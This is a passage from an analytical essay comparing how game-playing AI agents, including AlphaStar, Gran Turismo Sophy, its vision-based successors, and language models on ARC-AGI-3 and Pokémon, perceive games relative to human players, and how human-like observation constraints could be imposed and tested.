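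The raw-interface agent's average performance across three runs improved quickly over 100 training games. The human-style agent did not improve, even when Liu extended its training to 300 games.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of the view itself, because Liu seems to have changed the observations and the actions together. The main text presents the test as a comparison of interfaces, defined as observations plus actions, but the appendix describes only the change in actions.

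The clicking alone could explain the failure. Suppose an untrained agent acts at random. With the raw interface, it orders the main building to make a Probe once in 24 actions on average (three actions times eight units). With the human-style interface, it must first click on the building and then give the order. If the building covers 2% of the screen, the chance that a random pair of actions does this is

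1/5 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/1,250

An agent that rarely makes a Probe rarely gets a reward, so it has little to learn from, however good its view.

The test favoured the raw interface in other ways. Liu's charts for choosing the learning rate and batch size, two important training settings, come from raw-interface runs. The 300 games of 200 seconds add up to less than 17 hours of play, whereas DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once for each AlphaStar agent in training. A third agent that received the raw list but still had to click would help separate the two effects.

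Imitating people first avoids some of the difficulty, since the agent doesn't have to discover by chance that clicking on a building is useful. The agent in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* learned from about 18,000 recorded human games on one map, then improved by playing against built-in opponents. It sees 27 feature layers for the screen and 11 for the minimap, each 64 by 64 cells, and selects units by choosing points on the screen. The whole process took around ten days on one computer with a single graphics processor.

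The table gives its wins out of 100 games. Each range covers the three races the opponent could play, and the last column shows the most consistent of three training methods.

| Built-in opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 88–95 | 98–100 |
| Easy | 61–66 | 98 |
| Medium | 17–25 | 54–72 |
| Hard | 0–5 | 1–6 |

One agent with a human-style interface learned the full game well enough to beat a computer opponent that gives new players trouble. But it lost almost every game against the Hard opponent, which is two levels below Elite. AlphaStar's supervised agent with a camera beat the Elite opponent in 87% of its games.

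The interface is only one possible reason for this gap. AlphaStar's supervised agent learned from 971,000 recorded games, about 54 times as many as the smaller agent, and DeepMind had far more computing power. The smaller agent was also far from fitting its data when imitation training stopped, which suggests that more training could have made it much stronger.

Some of the agent's difficulties came from having to play like a human. It found control groups very hard to learn. Moving the camera was also a problem, because people often scroll, while the agent had to give exact coordinates for each camera position. Its designer therefore reduced every chain of camera moves in the recordings to its final position.

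### A race with measurements and a race with a picture

Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation racing game, allows a much closer comparison. Sony's research laboratory, Sony AI, trained both kinds of agent for it and tested them on the same tracks.

In 2021, image-based agents were behind agents that used measurements from the game. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on images of the game screen. In a time trial, where each car drives alone, it beat the game's built-in driver and placed in the top 10% of about 28,000 human players. Another agent already outperformed human players, but it used compact, precise measurements from the game instead of images.

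Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI introduced in 2022, also uses measurements, and it outperformed the best human drivers in both time trials and races. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) adopts Sophy's format for describing the road ahead, which gives the three-dimensional coordinates of 177 points along the track's left edge, centre line and right edge, as far as the car will travel in six seconds. At 200 kilometres an hour that is about 330 metres, so an agent with these coordinates has the exact shape of a bend before the exit comes into view. The coordinates count as permitted information because a human who has practised the track also knows the bend, though she has to rely on memory and doesn't remember the bend as coordinates.

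Vasco and colleagues built a driving agent that receives a colour image of the view from the front of the car ten times a second. The image is shrunk from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves one pixel for about every 500 in the original. The agent also receives 17 numbers about its own car: its velocity, acceleration and rotation in three dimensions, its steering, throttle and brake settings, and its recent steering.

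The agent was compared with people who had entered online time trials with the same car, track and conditions. Each of five training runs contributed 100 laps per track.

| Track | Human players | Agent's laps that beat the fastest human |
|---|---|---|
| Monza | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa | 144,308 | 100% |

This comparison is demanding because it sets the agent's ordinary laps against the best lap by anyone in a very large group. In one chicane at Monza (a tight S-shaped bend), the agent kept closer to the edge of the track and slowed only 16.5% as much as the fastest human, which gained it 0.24 seconds, though it was not faster on every part of the track.

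Vasco and colleagues also retrained Sophy with the same reward and training settings, and expected the picture-based agent to perform no better than Sophy. The two were about equally fast, so in this task an agent could drive about as well without exact information about the road ahead.

The agent, however, uses more than the image. It could not drive without the image, but it also drove worse when Vasco and colleagues removed its velocity readings. A human player has a speedometer and can judge much of the rest from how the scene moves, but doesn't receive the car's exact rotation in three dimensions. By the standards in the first section, the agent has closed most of the gap with human players in how it sees the track, but it still has an advantage in how it senses its own car.

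Another difference is that the game normally paused, for technical reasons, until the agent chose an action. Vasco and colleagues report that the trained agent still beat the best human times when the game ran in real time, so the pauses do not explain the result.

### Racing among other cars

A driver alone on a familiar track sees much the same thing on every lap, but other cars make the screen less informative because they block the view and can move out of it. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extends the picture-based agent to races with 20 cars and gives it a memory to keep track of cars it no longer sees. The researchers also switched off the on-screen speed and map display and covered the rear-view mirror, so in some respects the agent saw less than a human player does.

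In each test, the agent started last and raced for four laps against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Lee and colleagues ran the same races with a version of Sophy that had trained only against these drivers. A human expert with over 25 years of experience and a human champion with several world titles also took part. The main measure was the winning margin, the distance between the player and the best opponent at the finish.

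| Track | Picture-based agent compared with Sophy | Picture-based agent compared with the champion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Larger margin | Larger margin |
| Spa | About equal | Larger margin |
| Sarthe | More time in contact with other cars | Ahead of most of the champion's results, but with more contact |

The human results are less certain than the agent's because each person had only three trials per track, while each of the agent's three trained versions drove 500 races per track. The agent never raced against the human players, so its results don't show how it would handle a human who tried to block or deceive it.

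The Tokyo result is surprising, since one would expect exact measurements to help most on a narrow road between walls. Lee and colleagues suggest that Sophy's data lacked information about the opponents' cars that the picture shows. Sophy receives each opponent's position, velocity and acceleration, but not the direction in which the car points, so it treats every opponent as a point rather than a whole car.

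A little geometry shows why this could matter. A car of length L and width w that points at an angle θ to the road blocks a strip of width

w cos θ + L sin θ

A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.2 metres long blocks 1.8 metres of the track's width when it points straight ahead, and 2.5 metres when it turns by ten degrees. On a tight track, the extra 70 centimetres can determine whether another car has room to pass. Velocity helps Sophy infer which way a car is facing, because cars mostly travel in the direction they face, but it is a less reliable guide when a car is sliding.

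This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two agents also had different network designs. A simple test would be to give Sophy each opponent's direction and repeat the races. Structured data contain only what a designer thought to include, so they can omit things that are visible on screen, as OpenAI Five's early inputs omitted shrapnel zones.

Sophy's exact data seem to have helped at Sarthe. Most collisions there happened at the first corner, where all 20 cars arrive together, and Sophy spent less time in contact with other cars. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its precise perception.

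The agent needs memory to combine several images, because one image doesn't show how fast an opponent is moving or where a car went after it left the picture. In a shorter training experiment on the Tokyo track, an agent without memory could not overtake a single car.

Racing also suits a screen-only agent. Most of what matters is in front of the car, the agent never has to decide where to point the camera, and it controls only steering and a combined throttle and brake. A StarCraft player has to choose where to look and which of many units to command. Equal results in Gran Turismo therefore don't imply that a screen-only AlphaStar would match the original.

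### What a shared screen leaves unequal

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, so it can in principle measure the width of a health bar or a gap between objects to the nearest pixel. Suppose a hero in Dota 2 has a maximum health of 2,000 and a health bar 100 pixels wide. Each pixel then represents 20 health, so an agent that locates the end of the bar to the nearest pixel can calculate the hero's health to within 10.

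In the earlier example of a spell that deals 300 damage, the human player misjudged a target with 285 health 31% of the time. The pixel agent sees the same screen but would never misjudge that target, because its error is at most 10 and the target's health is 15 below the spell's damage.

Shrinking the image can change this. If the agent receives the picture at a quarter of its width, each pixel stands for 80 health and the error can be as large as 40. If the end of the bar is equally likely to fall anywhere within a pixel, the agent overestimates by more than 15 with probability

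(40 − 15) / 80 = 31%

which happens to match the human. Image resolution can therefore matter as much as the choice between a picture and a list. The match is fragile, though. When a bar covers half of a shrunken pixel, the pixel takes on an in-between colour, and a network could learn to read the health more precisely from that colour.

The Gran Turismo agents beat the fastest human laps using images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Vasco and colleagues found that reducing the image to 32 by 32 or removing the colour made the agent slower. They also switched off the on-screen display because its text would have been unreadable at such a low resolution.

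An agent and a person looking at the same screen still see it differently. The first layer of Lee and colleagues' network applies the same 32 filters to eight-by-eight-pixel patches across the whole image, moving four pixels at a time. It therefore processes a car near the edge the same way as one in the middle, whereas a person sees sharply only at the centre of her gaze.

Both Gran Turismo papers estimate which pixels most influenced an agent's action and compare them with where humans look. The most influential pixels showed distant features such as the treeline on straight roads, the kerbs in tight bends, and the lower parts and shadows of other cars when those were nearby. Human drivers look at similar things.

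But influence on a decision is different from looking. The agent receives every pixel at every step, so it still sees the kerb when the treeline has more influence. The similarity suggests that the agent and the driver use similar cues, though only the driver has to spend time moving from one to the next.

Some differences favour people. The racing agents receive no sound, so they cannot hear an engine or a sliding tyre. They also lack a human player's everyday knowledge, such as that a road at dusk is still the same road. Vasco and colleagues found that their agent drove much worse at a different time of day because the light had changed. The agent had trained for one combination of car, track and conditions, so its training did not require it to learn which changes it could ignore.

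Structured data don't supply this kind of knowledge either. Liu describes an online game in which invisible enemy units called Lurkers repeatedly drove AlphaStar's army back for several minutes. AlphaStar never built a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to do so. A human who knows that invisible units exist can work out the remedy from the rules.

### Training with information that is absent in play

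Both racing agents learned with help that they did not have when they raced. Their training used two networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how well the agent will do. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Only the actor drives after training ends, so the critic can use information that the actor never receives.

Vasco and colleagues gave their critic the exact coordinates of the track ahead instead of the image. In races with traffic, the critic also received the positions, velocities and accelerations of up to seven nearby cars in front and up to seven behind.

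AlphaStar's privileged baseline, mentioned in the first section, serves as the critic. This value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own during training.

To see why this helps, let G be the result of a game (1 for a win and 0 for a loss) and V the critic's prediction. In a simple version of the method, training depends on the difference:

A = G − V

If A is positive, the game went better than expected, and training makes the agent's recent actions more likely in similar situations. If A is negative, training makes them less likely.

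Suppose an agent often attacks without observing the size of the enemy's army. Half the time the army is small and the agent wins 90% of the games, and half the time it is large and the agent wins 20%. A critic that doesn't receive the army's size as input predicts a 55% chance of winning every time. When the agent loses, the critic's error doesn't show whether the attack was badly executed or the army was large. A critic that receives the army's size predicts 90% or 20%, so its errors depend less on luck.

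| Critic's information | Prediction | Variance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's view only | 55% | 0.25 |
| Both players' views | 90% or 20% | 0.125 |

The variance halves, so the agent needs roughly half as many games to learn equally reliable lessons. In this simple version, the extra information doesn't bias the lessons towards any action. The agent chooses without knowing the army's size, so on average the better prediction removes noise equally from all its choices.

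Real games contain many more hidden facts than this example, and the effect on AlphaStar was much larger. Vinyals and colleagues trained two agents against a fixed set of opponents, on one map and with only Protoss players. The agent whose value function received information from both sides won 82% of its games on average, while the one without the opponent's information won 22%.

By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 480 points, more than twice the 222 points between supervised agents with and without a camera. The two tests used different agents and opponents, so this comparison is only rough. Both agents in the value-function test saw the same things when they played, so the whole 480-point difference came from training.

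The racing experiments support the same conclusion. When Lee and colleagues gave the critic only what the actor received, the agent failed to win most of its test races. Vasco and colleagues also found that such a critic made their agent worse, and one of their training runs produced no useful driving.

These two tests are harder to interpret than AlphaStar's, which removed only the opponent's observations from the value function's inputs. Replacing coordinates with an image removes information, but it also requires the critic to learn to interpret images, and some of the drop in performance may come from that.

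### Is parity during the match enough?

The privileged information available to AlphaStar's value function probably doesn't make a match unfair to a human opponent, because AlphaStar doesn't use that function in play.

Human players also learn from information that they lack during a match. StarCraft II replays show both sides, so a player who lost to a surprise attack can see afterwards where the army was hiding. Nobody considers this unfair in her next game. The agent gets the same kind of lesson at every step of every training game, without having to work out which moment mattered.

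"Vision-based" describes what Lee and colleagues' agent uses in a race, but its training also depended on exact positions that only the game could supply. Its driving therefore shows that the picture contains enough information to drive well, but not that a machine could have learned to drive so well from the picture alone. The experiments with weaker critics suggest that these agents would have struggled to do so.

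The difference matters less when a simulator can supply exact coordinates throughout training and only the finished agent has to do without them. Both racing projects aim for this, with the eventual goal of controlling real cars using only the cars' cameras and sensors.

Parity during play hides changing facts more reliably than fixed ones. An opponent's army is in a different place in each game, so an agent cannot learn its current position from earlier games. But a race track stays the same, and a critic that knows its exact shape can help the actor memorise it. Vasco and colleagues found signs that their agent used distinctive scenery to work out where it was on the track. This is harmless in Gran Turismo, where people memorise tracks too. But if a game had a fixed fact that players could never discover, training could build that fact into the agent's behaviour, and checking its inputs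 during a match would not reveal the problem.

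## Do language models also play better from structured data than from the screen?

The agents in the earlier sections were each trained for one game, while a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is trained on a huge body of text. It takes in text as tokens (words, parts of words or single digits) and produces more text in reply. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. To play a game, either kind needs a harness, a program that sends the model an observation and passes the move in its reply to the game. The harness also determines what memory and tools the model has.

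The observation can be a screenshot, a text description, values from the game's memory or a mixture. Buddy, the agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), works mainly from game data but can take a screenshot when it gets stuck. Its designers added the screenshot tool because the data alone often don't make clear what is happening on the screen.

Models also process pictures and text differently. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VISTA* that a typical vision-language model converts each image once into an internal representation, which may lose details that matter later. A text grid gives every cell its own token, so neighbouring cells stay distinct, but the model has to reconstruct the layout. In a 64 by 64 grid written row by row, each cell is at least 64 tokens from the one directly below it.

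### Results from 2024 and 2025

Early vision-language models were poor at using pictures of games. *BALROG* (2024) tested models on a varied set of games, and several played worse when they received images.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025) gave models only the raw screen of ten popular 1990s games and a short description of the goals and controls. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark. In a lighter version that paused the game while the model was thinking, the best result was 1.6%. Slow replies were therefore part of the problem, but the benchmark had no structured version of the same games, so the scores don't show how much poor vision contributed.

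*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of vision, because its harness has separate modules for perception and memory. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the perception module reads the positions from the game's internal data and gives them to the model as symbols. Models played better with this module, while the memory module helped more in 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports the same pattern across ten models and four games, with perception helping most in Sokoban and Tetris, and memory in 2048 and Candy Crush.

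For Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, the perception module in *lmgame-Bench* instead uses OpenAI's o3 model to describe the screen in text. The player model gets this description, which contains only what o3 could find in the picture.

### The same puzzle as a picture and as text

*VisGym* (2026) tests the same models on the same puzzles in two formats, as images and as drawings made of keyboard characters. The comparison covers four tasks: correcting an equation made of matchsticks, walking through a maze, fitting pieces together and sliding blocks. GPT-5 did better with the text version on most of them, often succeeding three to four times as frequently as with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one task, worse on another and about the same on the other two. Open-weight models did badly in both formats.

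GPT-5 solved many of these puzzles as text, so its difficulty with the images was probably in reading them rather than in planning. The open models seem to have had trouble with planning too, because they still did poorly when given an exact description.

Text can also help a model learn. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents on four tasks, either with images alone or with images and captions. Captions helped in all four, most of all in a task about finding the longest path, where the agent with only images made little progress and the one with captions soon came close to the best possible score. Both agents had the picture, so the captions helped by making its contents easier to extract.

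*Where It Breaks* (2026) directly measures how well models read the screen. A model transcribes the whole map from each of 531 Pac-Man screenshots, and a transcription with any mistake counts as wrong.

| Training | Exact readings of the whole map |
|---|---|
| Vision trained on maps of one size | 48.2% |
| Vision trained on maps of several sizes | 75.5% |
| The same, with language training added | 80.4% |

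These tests are demanding because one misread cell fails the whole map, and a 25-by-21 map, the size used in the single-size training, has 525 cells. If mistakes were independent, a model that reads 48.2% of such maps perfectly would misread only about one cell in 720, and the model at 80.4% about one in 2,400. A rare mistake can still matter if the misread cell contains a ghost. This agent's harness also uses the game's internal state to propose moves and check their risks, so even a "visual" agent can depend on structured data.

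### What models and people receive in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes each observation as a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Human players see the grid as a coloured picture, but a model receives each cell as a whole number from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*.

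The two formats meet the standard of equal information because each number stands for one colour, but they make different facts easy to find. A model can subtract coordinates to learn that two objects are exactly 17 columns apart, while a person has to count cells. But the model has to work through rows of digits to find a shape or symmetry that a person recognises at a glance.

The rules of the benchmark make these differences less important than they would be in StarCraft II. Nothing changes until the player acts, and looking or thinking doesn't count as an action. A person can therefore stop and count cells, although the human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is based on

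(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25%. Precise observation can raise this score by preventing wrong moves, but not by saving time.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that neither perception nor the data format limits leading models. It reports as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. This result shows that the numeric data contains the information a model needs. It is weaker evidence that the model can read the data unaided, because the Duke harness lets it write Python code to process past frames. Code can find every cell with the value 9 even if the model would overlook some.

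Han and colleagues tested the format more directly by replacing the images in their VISTA harness with text grids and changing nothing else. The structured format gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, no clear advantage. Its scores were comparable in both formats, but with text it needed slightly more actions and used 71.9 million tokens per game, compared with 30.7 million with images.

The table shows how they built up the harness, starting from ARC Prize's own design. All the scores are for the 25 public games.

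| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, text grids | 13.33 |
| The same design, images | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time added | 51.66 |
| Continuous conversation added | 65.82 |
| Written notes added | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can reopen and enlarge added | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels added | 99.00 |

The rise from 13.33 to 47.32 does not by itself show how much seeing a picture helps, because ARC Prize's result came through a different way of accessing the model. Han and colleagues treat that result only as an outside reference. Images also take up much less of the model's context window. A text grid uses about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, and one action can return up to seven frames. A history of 175,000 tokens therefore has room for about six seven-frame actions as text, or about 80 as images. ARC Prize's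 harness discards the oldest turns when the history is full, so a model given text grids loses its earliest turns sooner.

Memory alone could produce a gain of similar size. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received text throughout, but its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old turns instead of deleting them. So forgetting probably explains much of the low score with text grids.

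The near-tie inside VISTA is hard to interpret because both formats scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for one to beat the other. Han and colleagues also cannot rule out that the models had encountered these public games in training, and a model that already knows a game needs less information from its observations in any format.

In the last row of the table, access to exact pixel values raised the score by 4.9 points, about as much as one fewer complete failure across the 25 games would. Three runs of the full harness scored between 98.90 and 99.23, but the version without pixel values has only one reported score. The gain may be real, but one run is not enough to establish its size.

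The model still did worse with more complicated pictures. When Han and colleagues rendered the same games in three dimensions, its score fell to 84.12 and it used 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. A text grid of the underlying game would be the same in both versions, so structured data might have helped here.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize attributes the gap to this difference in context management. The standard harness also supplied all the information needed to solve each game, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in what the model could observe.

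### What the Pokémon harnesses supplied

Pokémon runs are hard to compare when the observations, memory and tools all differ. In the early games, the player walks a character across a map of square tiles, trains creatures and battles other trainers, eight of whom award badges. Claude's public attempts at Pokémon Red began in 2025, and Gemini also had public runs.

In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw compares the two models' harnesses. Gemini received detailed text labels and a text version of a minimap. Claude had a grid of coordinates over its screenshot and a tool that walked the character to any valid position it chose. Bradshaw thought the labels and map gave Gemini a significant advantage because both models were bad at reading the screen, though he considered Claude's route-finding tool arguably better.

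In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, the blogger qingze adds details about Claude's harness and describes a new run with Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026.

| Run | Information beyond the plain picture | Help with movement and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Text read from the game's memory; a coordinate grid | A tool that walks to chosen coordinates; a knowledge base, which a second copy of Claude helps to maintain |
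| Gemini, 2025 | Text labels; a text minimap | A second copy of Gemini for finding routes |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's run | None, according to Anthropic | Not published |
| Claude Fable 5, qingze's run | None | The model's own notes; summaries of earlier turns |

Some values read from the game's memory go further beyond what a human player gets than others. A teaching version of Claude's harness supplies the text of conversations and the character's money, badges, creatures and coordinates. The conversations are already on the screen. A player can check money, badges and creatures in a menu, so supplying them only saves effort. The game doesn't display coordinates, but a player could work out relative positions by counting steps.

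It is harder to judge whether a minimap is fair. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer of Gemini's harness argues that the minimap isn't cheating, because humans build a mental map as they play and it makes up for the model's inability to do so. Its fog of war should keep it from revealing places the character hasn't been. But a stored map doesn't fade or contain mistakes as a person's mental map does, so the minimap may be better than the human ability it replaces.

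Other developers found that format mattered too. *Research Notes* describes runs of Pokémon Red with three models, in which the developer noticed that Claude couldn't tell which tile was which. He let the models attach permanent text labels to map coordinates and saw an immediate but marginal benefit. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a later version of the software that replaced coloured squares on the screenshot with words such as "Impassable", which seemed to help. These are developers' impressions from a few long runs, not controlled tests.

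### Why completion times mislead

When Bradshaw wrote his comparison, Gemini's current run had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude's about 215,000. The difference doesn't measure their relative skill, because the models received different help. What counts as one action also varies between harnesses. Walking twelve tiles may take one request to a route-finding tool, but a model that presses one button at a time needs twelve actions.

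The harnesses also changed between runs, so a newer model's faster progress can come partly from a better harness. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red with a new tool for enlarging parts of the screen. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* acknowledges that Claude's harness had changed fairly often and that the game is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark.

Completion times in hours are also hard to compare with a child's, because the model's hours include the time it takes to generate each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue, while qingze puts a human playthrough of FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, at about 25 hours. The same play can also look very slow or very fast depending on which clock is used. In qingze's run, Fable 5 played for about six hours and 45 minutes, but the clock inside the game advanced by only about 19 minutes. That gap is difficult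 to reconcile with qingze's statement that the game never paused.

A child also gets different information than the model does. She sees the character move continuously and hears a bump when it walks into a wall. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "essentially blind" between frames and couldn't hear the bumps. But the child has no program giving her the character's coordinates.

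Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game data, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat it with a vision-only harness. In qingze's replication, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns. This supports the claim that the model can make progress from screenshots, though it doesn't verify the rest of Anthropic's run.

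A model in a vision-only harness still has its prior knowledge of the game. In qingze's run, Fable 5's notes included where to go and whom to talk to for a parcel 141 turns before it received the parcel, even though the harness included an explicit instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon. A child who hasn't read a guide must explore to learn what the model remembers. The model also has less to work out from the screen if it already knows where the next town is.

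The label "vision-only" also needs checking. qingze examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gave the model screenshots alone. Some described as using only the screen also read coordinates from the game's memory, and one never passed the screenshot to the model.

### Making up for weak vision or exceeding human sight

If a model plays better with structured data, the data may be making up for its poor reading of the screen, giving it information that a human player couldn't perceive in the time available, or both.

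In the earlier example of a spell that deals 300 damage, the human player misjudged a target with 285 health 31% of the time. Suppose a vision-language model reads the same health bar less accurately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 80 instead of her 30. It would misjudge the target 43% of the time. If a harness then supplied the exact number, the model's misjudgment rate would fall to zero. The first 12 percentage points of that improvement would bring the model to the human's level, and the remaining 31 would give it an advantage over her.

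A comparison between a screenshot and exact data measures only the total. Separating the two parts requires a third format, which contains what people can report after seeing the same screen for as long as the game allows, including their mistakes and omissions. If S is the model's average score in each format, then

compensation for weak vision = S(human-level description) − S(screenshot)

gain beyond human perception = S(exact data) − S(human-level description)

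The description should use the same layout as the exact data, with some values blurred or missing. Otherwise the result could reflect how easily the model reads a particular layout, as the Pokémon developers found with their labels.

| Result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Human-level description and exact data tie; screenshot is worse | Structured data only make up for weak vision |
| Screenshot and human-level description tie; exact data are better | Structured data only exceed human perception |
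| Exact data are best and the screenshot is worst | Both |
| All three tie | The format makes no measurable difference in this game |

The comparisons in *VisGym* and *Gym-V* have no such middle condition. The closest is probably the use of o3 to describe Super Mario Bros., because o3's descriptions can contain mistakes, though a model's rather than a person's.

For slow puzzles, the human-level description would often match the exact data, because a person with enough time can copy out a maze correctly. Giving GPT-5 the maze as text therefore probably just makes up for its weaker reading of the image. A test by Han and colleagues suggests the same. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 39 visual questions about mazes and tangled lines. It answered 41.0% correctly from a single look at each image, and 63.2% on average when it could enlarge parts of the image and read exact pixel values. People averaged about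 92%, so the model still did worse than people on this task even with pixel values that no human could read by eye.

In a real-time game, exact data would probably make the game state easier for a language model to read and also give it an information advantage over human players. In the earlier example of a StarCraft fight with 60 units, a list of the units would save the model from having to interpret a crowded screen, but it would also give the model more information than a human player has time to read.

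## How can an equal view be imposed and tested?

A designer who wants an agent to see a game as people do can filter the data it receives, penalize it for looking, make its numbers less precise, show it only the screen image, or blur most of that image. The table lists these constraints from loosest to strictest.

| Constraint | Advantage it removes | Advantage it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
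| Hide attributes outside a camera | Reading distant units without looking | Exact values for everything in view | The agent must learn to move the camera |
| Charge for looking | Gathering information without losing time or actions | Exact values after each look | Human data to set the price |
| Round numbers or add noise | Exact readings | Reading every unit in view at once | Measurements of human error |
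| Supply only rendered pixels | A ready-made list of units | Equal sharpness across the whole screen | Drawing the game and learning to interpret it |
| Limit sharp sight to a movable point | Taking in the whole screen at once | Precise measurement wherever the agent looks | Learning where to look |

### Hiding distant details and charging for looks

A camera filter blanks some fields in a list, which takes almost no computing. AlphaStar's camera works this way, and its use came with a drop in a supervised agent's win rate from 96% to 87%. A stricter filter could also blank the agent's own units when they are off camera.

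The filter's main drawback is that it makes training harder. Liu warns that while an agent is still moving its camera at random, training it to do anything else may be impractical. Liu suggests using simple hand-written rules to steer the camera until the agent can select and command units, then training the agent to control the camera itself.

Even an agent limited to a camera view may look around faster than a person can. If it acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, it can change its view 15 times a second, about five times as often as people move their eyes. The Atari agent in *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor* (2023) has separate "visual actions" that move its focus at every step, apparently without giving up a move in the game.

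*CR-Eyes* (2026) describes an Atari agent that chooses among 25 viewing positions on a five-by-five grid and remembers the last four patches it saw. Longer eye movements take more time, according to a standard model of human vision, and the agent receives separate penalties for moving its gaze and for pausing. The designers set both penalties by searching for the values that best matched human data, so some of the agent's resemblance to people comes from this fitting. A stronger test would use the same penalties in a game that was not used to set them.

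In StarCraft II, the interface could hide a Medivac's exact health until the agent moves its camera to the unit and clicks on it. The information would then be nearly as hard for the agent to get as for a person, provided that both actions count towards the agent's action cap and take as long as they take a person.

### Making the numbers less exact

Rounding a number or adding a random error is just as cheap, but an agent can undo a careless version. If every observation carries a fresh, independent error with standard deviation s, the average of n observations has an error of only

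s / √n

Suppose a designer adds the human error from the earlier spell example, a standard deviation of 30 health points, to OpenAI Five's health readings. The agent observes the game 7.5 times a second. If the target's health stays at 285 for two seconds, the agent can average 15 readings and reduce its error to about 8 points. Its chance of misjudging whether a 300-damage spell will kill the target then falls from 31% to 3%.

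To prevent this, the designer could draw one error per look and keep it until the agent looks away. Rounding has a similar weakness. If a unit's health is falling steadily, the moment when the rounded value changes reveals the true value almost exactly. To hide it, the designer would have to make the rounded value change slightly early or late, at random.

To measure human error, an experimenter could show players short clips of fights and ask how much health a unit had left. This would take a few weeks of laboratory work, much less effort than training an agent.

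### From the whole picture to a point of sharp sight

An agent given only the rendered picture no longer receives the list, with its separate entries for units that overlap on the screen. OpenAI was put off by the resources needed to draw so many frames, but the picture-based racing agents show that the approach can work in a suitable game. The agent can still measure the picture to the pixel, however, and see all of it equally sharply.

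*STAR-RT* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) describes a program that plays two browser games from screenshots, with sharp sight only around a movable point. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tried filming the monitor with a video camera, but motion blur, lens distortion, interference patterns and ghosts of earlier frames made these images much harder to use. Filming would hinder an agent without making its view more human, because most of these flaws come from the camera.

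In Canabalt, the first of the two games, a man runs across rooftops at increasing speed, and the player presses one key to make him jump. STAR-RT takes a screenshot, keeps the area around its gaze point sharp, and blurs the rest more the farther it is from that point. It then detects edges and conspicuous spots, and a small network classifies the patches around those spots as runner, crate, falling drill or other. Hand-written rules decide where to look next and when to jump. Kotseruba and Tsotsos based these rules on the eye movements of three players from their laboratory. The players looked first at the runner, then along the roof to the next obstacle, and followed that obstacle until they could jump.

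| Game | STAR-RT | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Canabalt | Average just over 3,000 metres; best of 1,000 games 25,254 | Average about 2,500; experts at least 10,000; record 30,760 |
| Robot Unicorn Attack | Best game 72,697 points | Experts about 80,000 to 100,000 |

Kotseruba and Tsotsos call these scores comparable to those of human experts. The best Canabalt game was at that level and would have ranked 18th on the website's all-time list, but the average game was only a little better than an average player's.

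STAR-RT held the jump key for 92 milliseconds on average, compared with 180 for a human player, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute its precise jumps partly to this finer control. So its scores don't show how well a player with human motor control would do with the same view.

The program's view may also have been more generous than a person's. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say the sharp area is two degrees in diameter in one place and two degrees in radius in another. On their monitor, at the viewing distance they used, it would cover about 8% of the frame's width in the first case and about 16% in the second, but they also write that it covers about a third. None of the 13 settings they list makes the program wait while its gaze moves.

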